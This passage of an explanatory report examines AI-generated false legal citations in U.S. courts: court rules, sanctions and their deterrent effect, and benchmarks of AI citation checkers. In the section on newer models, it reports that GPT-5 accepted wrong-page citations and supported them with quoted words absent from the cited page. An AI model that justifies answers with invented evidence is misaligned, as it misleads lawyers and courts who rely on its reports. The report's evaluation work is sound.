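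The Fifth Circuit proposed a rule requiring lawyers and pro se litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output for accuracy. Many of the 13 public comments argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal and put a reminder on its website. The Ninth Circuit relies on the signature. A December 2025 committee note says that whoever signs a filing attests to its accuracy, however they prepared it.

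By contrast, the Tenth Circuit adopted a rule in November 2026 requiring human review of filings that use AI. For the trial courts, Barksdale proposes adding to Rule 11 a certification that cited authorities exist, which would apply whether or not AI produced the citations.

Professional guidance mostly applies existing duties to AI tools. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, says lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the tools they use, or help from someone who has it, and must carefully review any output they give to a court. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. Law firm managers must set clear policies on AI use. Vaquill AI also notes that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that might later reveal it to others.

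Supporters of special rules can point to the gap in Rule 11 that Barksdale wants to close and that Williams tried to use. A certification also requires a separate signature, which may make a busy lawyer stop and think. It could help pro se litigants most, because they would see a warning about invented cases in the court's paperwork.

Opponents reply that the duty already exists and that courts have enforced it without difficulty. The gap hardly matters on appeal, because the appellate rules expressly require parties to cite authorities for their arguments, and the Ninth Circuit held that a fabricated citation is not an authority. A rule about AI would also not cover errors people make without AI. Lawyers can also ignore a new rule as easily as an existing one. Sethi's firm said it had banned generative AI and required drafters to check every citation, and Williams's firm had a verification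 policy.

Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use seems less useful than requiring them to certify that every cited case exists. Disclosure would have told judges which filings to check first when only a few used AI, but it becomes less useful as more do. Certification directly addresses fake citations. It would not stop a lawyer who signs without reading, but it would remove the argument that a fake citation is harmless when the filing states the law correctly.

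### Do penalties deter?

The Fifth Circuit rejected its proposed AI rule because it thought existing rules were enough to deter misconduct. In *Fletcher*, it wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and judges' warnings. This doesn't show how many false citations there would have been without the penalties, though it sounds like an admission that deterrence has failed.

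There are several reasons to expect only a weak effect from fines. With e as the share of AI-drafted filings that contain a false citation and n as the chance that a court notices and writes about it, the expected fine for filing without checking is roughly

e × n × 0.27 × $3,000

where 0.27 is the share of documented lawyers' cases with a monetary penalty and $3,000 is the median amount. If e were 10% and n were 25%, both invented figures, the expected fine would be about $20. Spending five minutes on each of 20 citations takes 100 minutes, which is worth far more than that to a lawyer. Using the median also leaves out the few very large awards, but even an average fine ten times as high would raise the figure only to about $200.

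Lawyers also fear suspension, losing clients and public embarrassment, which may matter more than the money. Sethi and Rounds had to send the order against them to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. Like fines, these consequences follow only if someone notices the false citations. In this formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling every fine.

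Some lawyers have filed false citations again soon after a court confronted them. Wilson apologized to the Mississippi court in January 2026, and in March she filed two documents with nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Hersh filed her brief in *Fletcher* about three months after another federal court sanctioned her for reckless conduct. In October 2025 a federal judge in Washington warned a lawyer that he would not tolerate further violations. The Daily Record (2026) reports that another lawyer, apparently from the same firm, filed a faulty motion in Maryland less than a month later.

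None of these lawyers is known to have paid a fine for false citations before doing it again. Wilson had been through a hearing but was not penalized until June, the court that first sanctioned Hersh had declined to order her to pay anything, and the Washington judge had only issued a warning. These cases are evidence that warnings sometimes fail. They provide little evidence about fines, and none about how many other lawyers became more careful after a warning, since careful lawyers don't appear in the database.

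National figures also can't show whether penalties deter bad filings. Documented cases rose in 2025 along with penalties, but so did AI use. Each publicized penalty also makes opponents and judges more alert, so it could reduce bad filings and still increase documented cases. Penalties may have contributed to the possible decline in the autumn of 2026, but every part of the country had both better AI models and more sanctions, so there is no comparison group to separate their effects.

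Researchers could test whether Oregon's schedule of fines deters false citations. They could take random samples of appellate briefs from before and after December 2025, check every citation, and do the same in a similar state without such a schedule. If the share of briefs with false citations fell by more in Oregon, the difference would be an estimate of the schedule's effect. Researchers would also need to know how many briefs in each state used AI, since a change in AI use could produce the same result.

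Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 1% of briefs contain a false citation and the price list halves that to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs from before and 4,700 from after. If they added a comparison state, they would need roughly 11,000 briefs from each state in each period. A smaller study could follow lawyers after their first documented case and compare those who were fined with those who were warned. However, judges tend to fine the worse offenders, who may be more likely to reoffend anyway.

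Both studies require records that link filings, errors and penalties, which the federal judiciary does not systematically keep. Shah and Levy's planned study of hallucinated citations could supply error rates for a large set of federal filings, but someone would then have to match those rates with the penalties in each court.

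## Can software catch false citations before a judge relies on them?

Software can find most citations to cases that do not exist. It is less reliable at detecting when a filing misuses a real case, and it raises many false alarms, so someone still has to check every warning. But it could make fines a stronger deterrent by making false citations more likely to be caught.

A program can check in seconds whether a case exists, but it needs the text of the opinion with its page numbers to check whether the filing describes the case accurately. Until the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, finishes its free citator, Hicks recommends using a commercial one to check whether a later court has overturned the decision.

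### Looking up a citation on CourtListener

Anyone can check a citation on CourtListener's free Citation Lookup page. The lookup matches the volume, reporter and page, but the user has to compare the case names. For example, one of the false citations that Liu and colleagues created for their tests is "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338". The real case at 15 F.3d 1338 is *Cinel v. Connick*, so a user who compared the names would see that the citation is false.

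The page checks only the first citation in any text pasted into it. *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024) announced a version for whole documents that other programs can use. It accepts about 50 pages of text per request and now covers 18.1 million citations, up from nearly ten million at launch. It does not look up statutes, law journals or short forms such as "id.", which refers back to the previous citation.

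Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* gives an example of each possible result.

| Result | Example | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 576 U.S. 644 | A case exists there (*Obergefell v. Hodges*) |
| Not found | 1 U.S. 200 | The reporter exists, but CourtListener has no match |
| Unknown reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 | The citation is invented or badly garbled |
| Several matches | 1 H. 150 | "H." can stand for three reporters, and two have a case there |

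A search that finds nothing is the hardest result to interpret, because the user may have entered the wrong page for a real case. In the Princeton tests, an AI agent looked up "130 S. Ct. 608" and found nothing because *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* starts on page 599. Page 608 is the pincite, the specific page being cited within the case.

CourtListener may also have a case but lack its citation. Publishers such as Westlaw and LexisNexis create many citations, and Free Law Project has to scan their books to get them. In *I can't find something when I search CourtListener. Help?*, Free Law Project warns of a gap in these citations from about 2018 onwards. It also estimates that CourtListener has more than 99.9% of the country's published precedential decisions, but that excludes the many rulings that courts never designated as precedent.

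A missing result is therefore stronger evidence for some citations than for others. If the lookup can't find a published federal appeals decision from 1995, the case probably doesn't exist under that citation. If it can't find a Westlaw number, that is almost no evidence that the citation is false. For a published decision from 2023, the next step is to search by case name and docket number.

The agent handled *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, similarly. CourtListener had no match for the number, but the agent searched the web and found a federal court document citing the decision. This is good evidence that the case exists, though such evidence is weaker now that false citations can spread from one document to the next.

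### Princeton's test of AI checkers

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark that measures how well AI models find false citations. It has 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from their collection of pre-chatbot appellate briefs and inserted errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are AI-written summaries of what a case held, which the researchers checked against Westlaw. They tested the models on 390 of the texts.

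Their checker is an agent, an AI model that can take several actions in a row and choose each one based on the last result. It starts by listing every citation, quotation and claimed holding in the excerpt. It then looks up citations, searches CourtListener or the web, opens opinions and searches within them. After each action, it updates a written record of whether each item is correct, hallucinated or pending. It can take up to 30 steps per excerpt.

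The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, with the model Opus 4.8. Precision is the share of a checker's warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real errors it finds.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 16.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% |

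GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code, but most of its warnings were wrong. A lawyer checking a brief before filing may accept false warnings to avoid missing an error, while a clerk screening hundreds of filings may not.

Results also varied a lot by type of error. This table gives the recall for each.

| Type of error | GPT-5 as an agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
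| Name and citation do not match | 100% | 83.8% |
| False quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |

The perfect score on nonexistent cases probably overstates how well GPT-5 would do on real filings. To ensure these citations were false, the researchers used reporters that do not exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". Chatbots usually invent cases in real reporters, such as F.3d. A lookup then returns "not found" instead of "unknown reporter", and the checker has to work out whether the case is fake or just missing from the database.

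The benchmark hardly tests that decision, because the researchers altered only citations that CourtListener could find. A checker that accepted every citation CourtListener could not find, as long as it named a real reporter, would lose little on this benchmark but would let through many of the fabrications that reach courts.

The score for misrepresented holdings may also be too high. About 258 of the benchmark's 416 examples come from the AI-written summaries, each of which makes one statement about one case. In a real brief, the checker first has to identify which part of a long argument a citation is supposed to support.

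Many of the agent's failures had little to do with law. GPT-5 used all 30 steps it was allowed on 29.5% of the excerpts, and it ran out of steps before it finished checking more than a third of the errors it missed. In about 40% of the excerpts, it repeated a lookup it had already made. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half of the excerpts had no more than two citations. One brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations, so checking a whole brief this way could take thousands of steps.

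### False alarms on real cases

The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 87 of them (66%), apparently because it treated a missing result as proof that the citation was invented. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 33 (25%), verified 40 through other sources, and left 33 undecided.

Claude Code flagged only 14. It often searched for the opinion itself, because CourtListener may have a decision without its Westlaw number. This avoids false alarms, but a brief that cited a real case with another case's Westlaw number might pass because the number isn't checked.

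### Why most warnings could be wrong

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are false. If the share in real filings is much lower, most of a checker's warnings could be wrong even if its error rates stay the same.

Claude Code wrongly flags an estimated 6% of correct citations, based on its precision and recall. Applied to the whole benchmark, its recall of 62.8% means it finds about 695 of the 1,107 errors. Its precision is 76.1%, so those 695 would be 76.1% of about 913 warnings. The other 218 warnings would be false alarms, out of 3,392 correct citations.

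Now suppose that Claude Code checks 1,000 citations from real filings and that 2% of them, or 20, are false. It would find about 13 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 63 of the 980 correct ones. Only 13 of the 76 warnings, or 17%, would be right. More generally, if b is the share of citations that are false, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then the share of warnings that are right is

b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

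| Share of citations that are false | Correct warnings per 1,000 citations | False warnings per 1,000 citations | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 | 64 | 2% |
| 2% | 13 | 63 | 17% |
| 10% | 63 | 58 | 52% |
| 25% | 157 | 48 | 77% |

The 2% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real share. The calculation also assumes that the 390 test texts have the same mix of errors as the whole benchmark, that each false warning concerns a different correct citation, and that the checker would do equally well on real filings. The 6% is a rough estimate because the researchers counted flagged passages, and one citation can have several.

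Even with these numbers, the checker would save a lot of work. If each check takes five minutes, a clerk could go through the 76 warnings in a little over six hours, while checking all 1,000 citations would take 83 hours. A clerk who checked only the warnings would miss seven of the 20 false citations, but a clerk without a checker might not have time to look up any.

False alarms matter more if a court acts on warnings without checking them. If the software wrongly flags 6% of correct citations and its errors are independent, a brief with 20 correct citations has about a 70% chance of at least one warning. A court that issued an order to show cause after every warning would therefore send one to most lawyers who filed such a brief.

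Software for checking academic references has the same problem. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. Badalova and Mayr also note that AI detectors can't replace these tools, because detectors don't check whether a reference exists.

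### Can newer models tell whether a case supports a point?

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a passage of legal writing and the text of the authority it cited, then asked whether that text supported the point it was cited for. Verma created false citations by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number within the right case. These are the results on legal briefs for three of the newest models tested.

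| Model | Wrong case found | Wrong page found | Correct citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.4% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

The models almost always noticed when a cited case was unrelated, but they often accepted the wrong page of the right case. They did worse on court opinions, where GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages. Some of these misses may not be real mistakes, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

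In one example, a passage quoted the words "statements must be analyzed in context" from a decision about Donald Trump's Atlantic City casino. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which discusses competition among casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with words that do not appear on that page. It did this in about two thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, so a lawyer can't rely on a checker's explanation without opening the case.

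Most of these citations came with a quotation. When GPT-5 missed an error in a citation with a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search could have caught many of these errors if it allowed for brackets and omitted words. Verma instead told the models to look for the quoted words. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 then caught 91% of the errors in briefs, up from 64%, but it also wrongly flagged 24% of correct citations, up from 15%.

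These results cast doubt on an explanation that Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave in May. GPT-5 had found only 18.2% of wrong pincites, and they attributed this to missing page numbers, not to the model's ability. Missing page numbers do matter, since about a fifth of the opinions their agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. But Verma's models were given the right page and still missed many errors, so better data would solve only part of the problem.

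Neither study covers models from the second half of 2026, which may do better. But Verma's results suggest that newer models are not always better checkers, since GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning found fewer wrong pages than the older GPT-5.

### Who has the cases and the page numbers

Court opinions are in the public domain, but no free American service has all of them with their official page numbers. The Free Law Project runs about 200 programs that download new decisions from court websites. These copies lack the official citation and page numbers, which don't exist until a publisher prints the decision in a reporter.

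*Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (Palin, 2026) describes the attempt to close this gap. Harvard has digitized older reporters, but its collection ends in 2018. By April 2026 the Free Law Project had scanned more than 200,000 pages of later volumes, and it hoped to reach 2.5 million by the autumn. Publishers sometimes claim copyright in their editorial notes, so the project's software has to remove them from every page.

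A simpler solution is for courts to number their own decisions. About 20 states already issue such neutral citations, which do not depend on a publisher's books. If every court did this and numbered the paragraphs in each decision, a free checker could verify most new citations down to the exact passage.

Until then, a full check often requires a paid service. Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers charge up to $100 per query and that PACER, the federal courts' document system, charges by the page. Some decisions are hard to find even for people willing to pay. Free websites generally do not carry state trial court decisions, according to LLRX's *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?* (2024).

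Verma writes that database lookups largely solve the problem of fake cases. That claim is fair for a law firm with Westlaw, but much less so for a pro se litigant with only CourtListener.

In Canada, the legal profession's regulators maintain CanLII, a free database with judgments from every jurisdiction and nearly complete coverage since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't reasonably expect the same check from people without a subscription to a legal database. CanLII is less useful to software than to human readers, because in May 2026 it did not allow automated agents to use it.

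### What lawyers can use

Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* lists several citation checkers available to lawyers in 2026. LawDroid CiteCheck AI compares citations with public databases such as CourtListener and checks up to five documents for free. CiteSentinel, which checks only whether cases are valid, starts at $19.99 per document. Others, such as BriefCatch RealityCheck, also look for misquotations and misrepresented holdings. Black, who works for a legal software company, gives no error rates for any of them.

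Some vendors publish tests of their own products, but these can be nearly useless as evidence of accuracy. Filevine, a legal software company, ran its checker on 68 filings that had already got lawyers into trouble. The checker flagged 38.2% of the 2,073 citations for review and found at least one issue in every filing. The filings averaged about 30 citations each, so a program that flagged 38% of citations at random would almost always flag at least one in every filing too.

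Filevine sensibly blocked web searches so that the checker could not find news reports about the sanctions. It reports that the checker caught defects the courts had identified. But the company admits it did not measure how many errors the checker missed or how many of its warnings were false. To do that, it would have to verify every citation by hand and include filings without known problems.

Georgia Tech has released a free citation checker with public code. It looks up each cited case and checks whether the case supports what the filing says. *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that the team tried the tool on 26 real filings with false citations and that it takes about eight minutes per document. The article gives no accuracy figures, but the team published its test data, so others can measure the tool's accuracy.

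A clean report from any of these programs would presumably not satisfy the Tenth Circuit's rule on human review.

### Screening by courts

Automatic screening of filings by courts still seems limited to proposals and sales offers. eCourtDate's *AI Filing Detection Software* advertises a product that checks cited authorities and sends any warnings to a human reviewer, but never rejects a filing by itself. That limit is sensible given the likely number of false alarms.

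Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could use software to flag citation problems when someone files a document, or before. The closest existing example they mention is a set of AI tools from Stanford and Los Angeles County that screen default judgments for defects. Individual judges may already be running their own checks. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* cites a December 2025 survey in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges said they used at least one AI tool in their work. The most common use was legal research, but the survey figures do not show how many judges use AI to check citations.

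False alarms would do much less harm if the warning went to the filer first. The court's filing system could list the citations it can't find and prompt the filer to attach a copy of each decision or correct the citation. A lawyer who found the case on Westlaw could attach it in a minute or two, and a pro se litigant would learn, before a judge or opponent had spent any time on it, that the case may not exist. This would not stop someone determined to deceive the court, since the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* responded to a request for copies by submitting invented opinions.

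Courts could also start by using the software on orders that lawyers draft for judges to sign. These are far less numerous than filings, so a clerk could check every warning by hand. A missed error in an order also does more damage than one in a filing, as it did in the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*.
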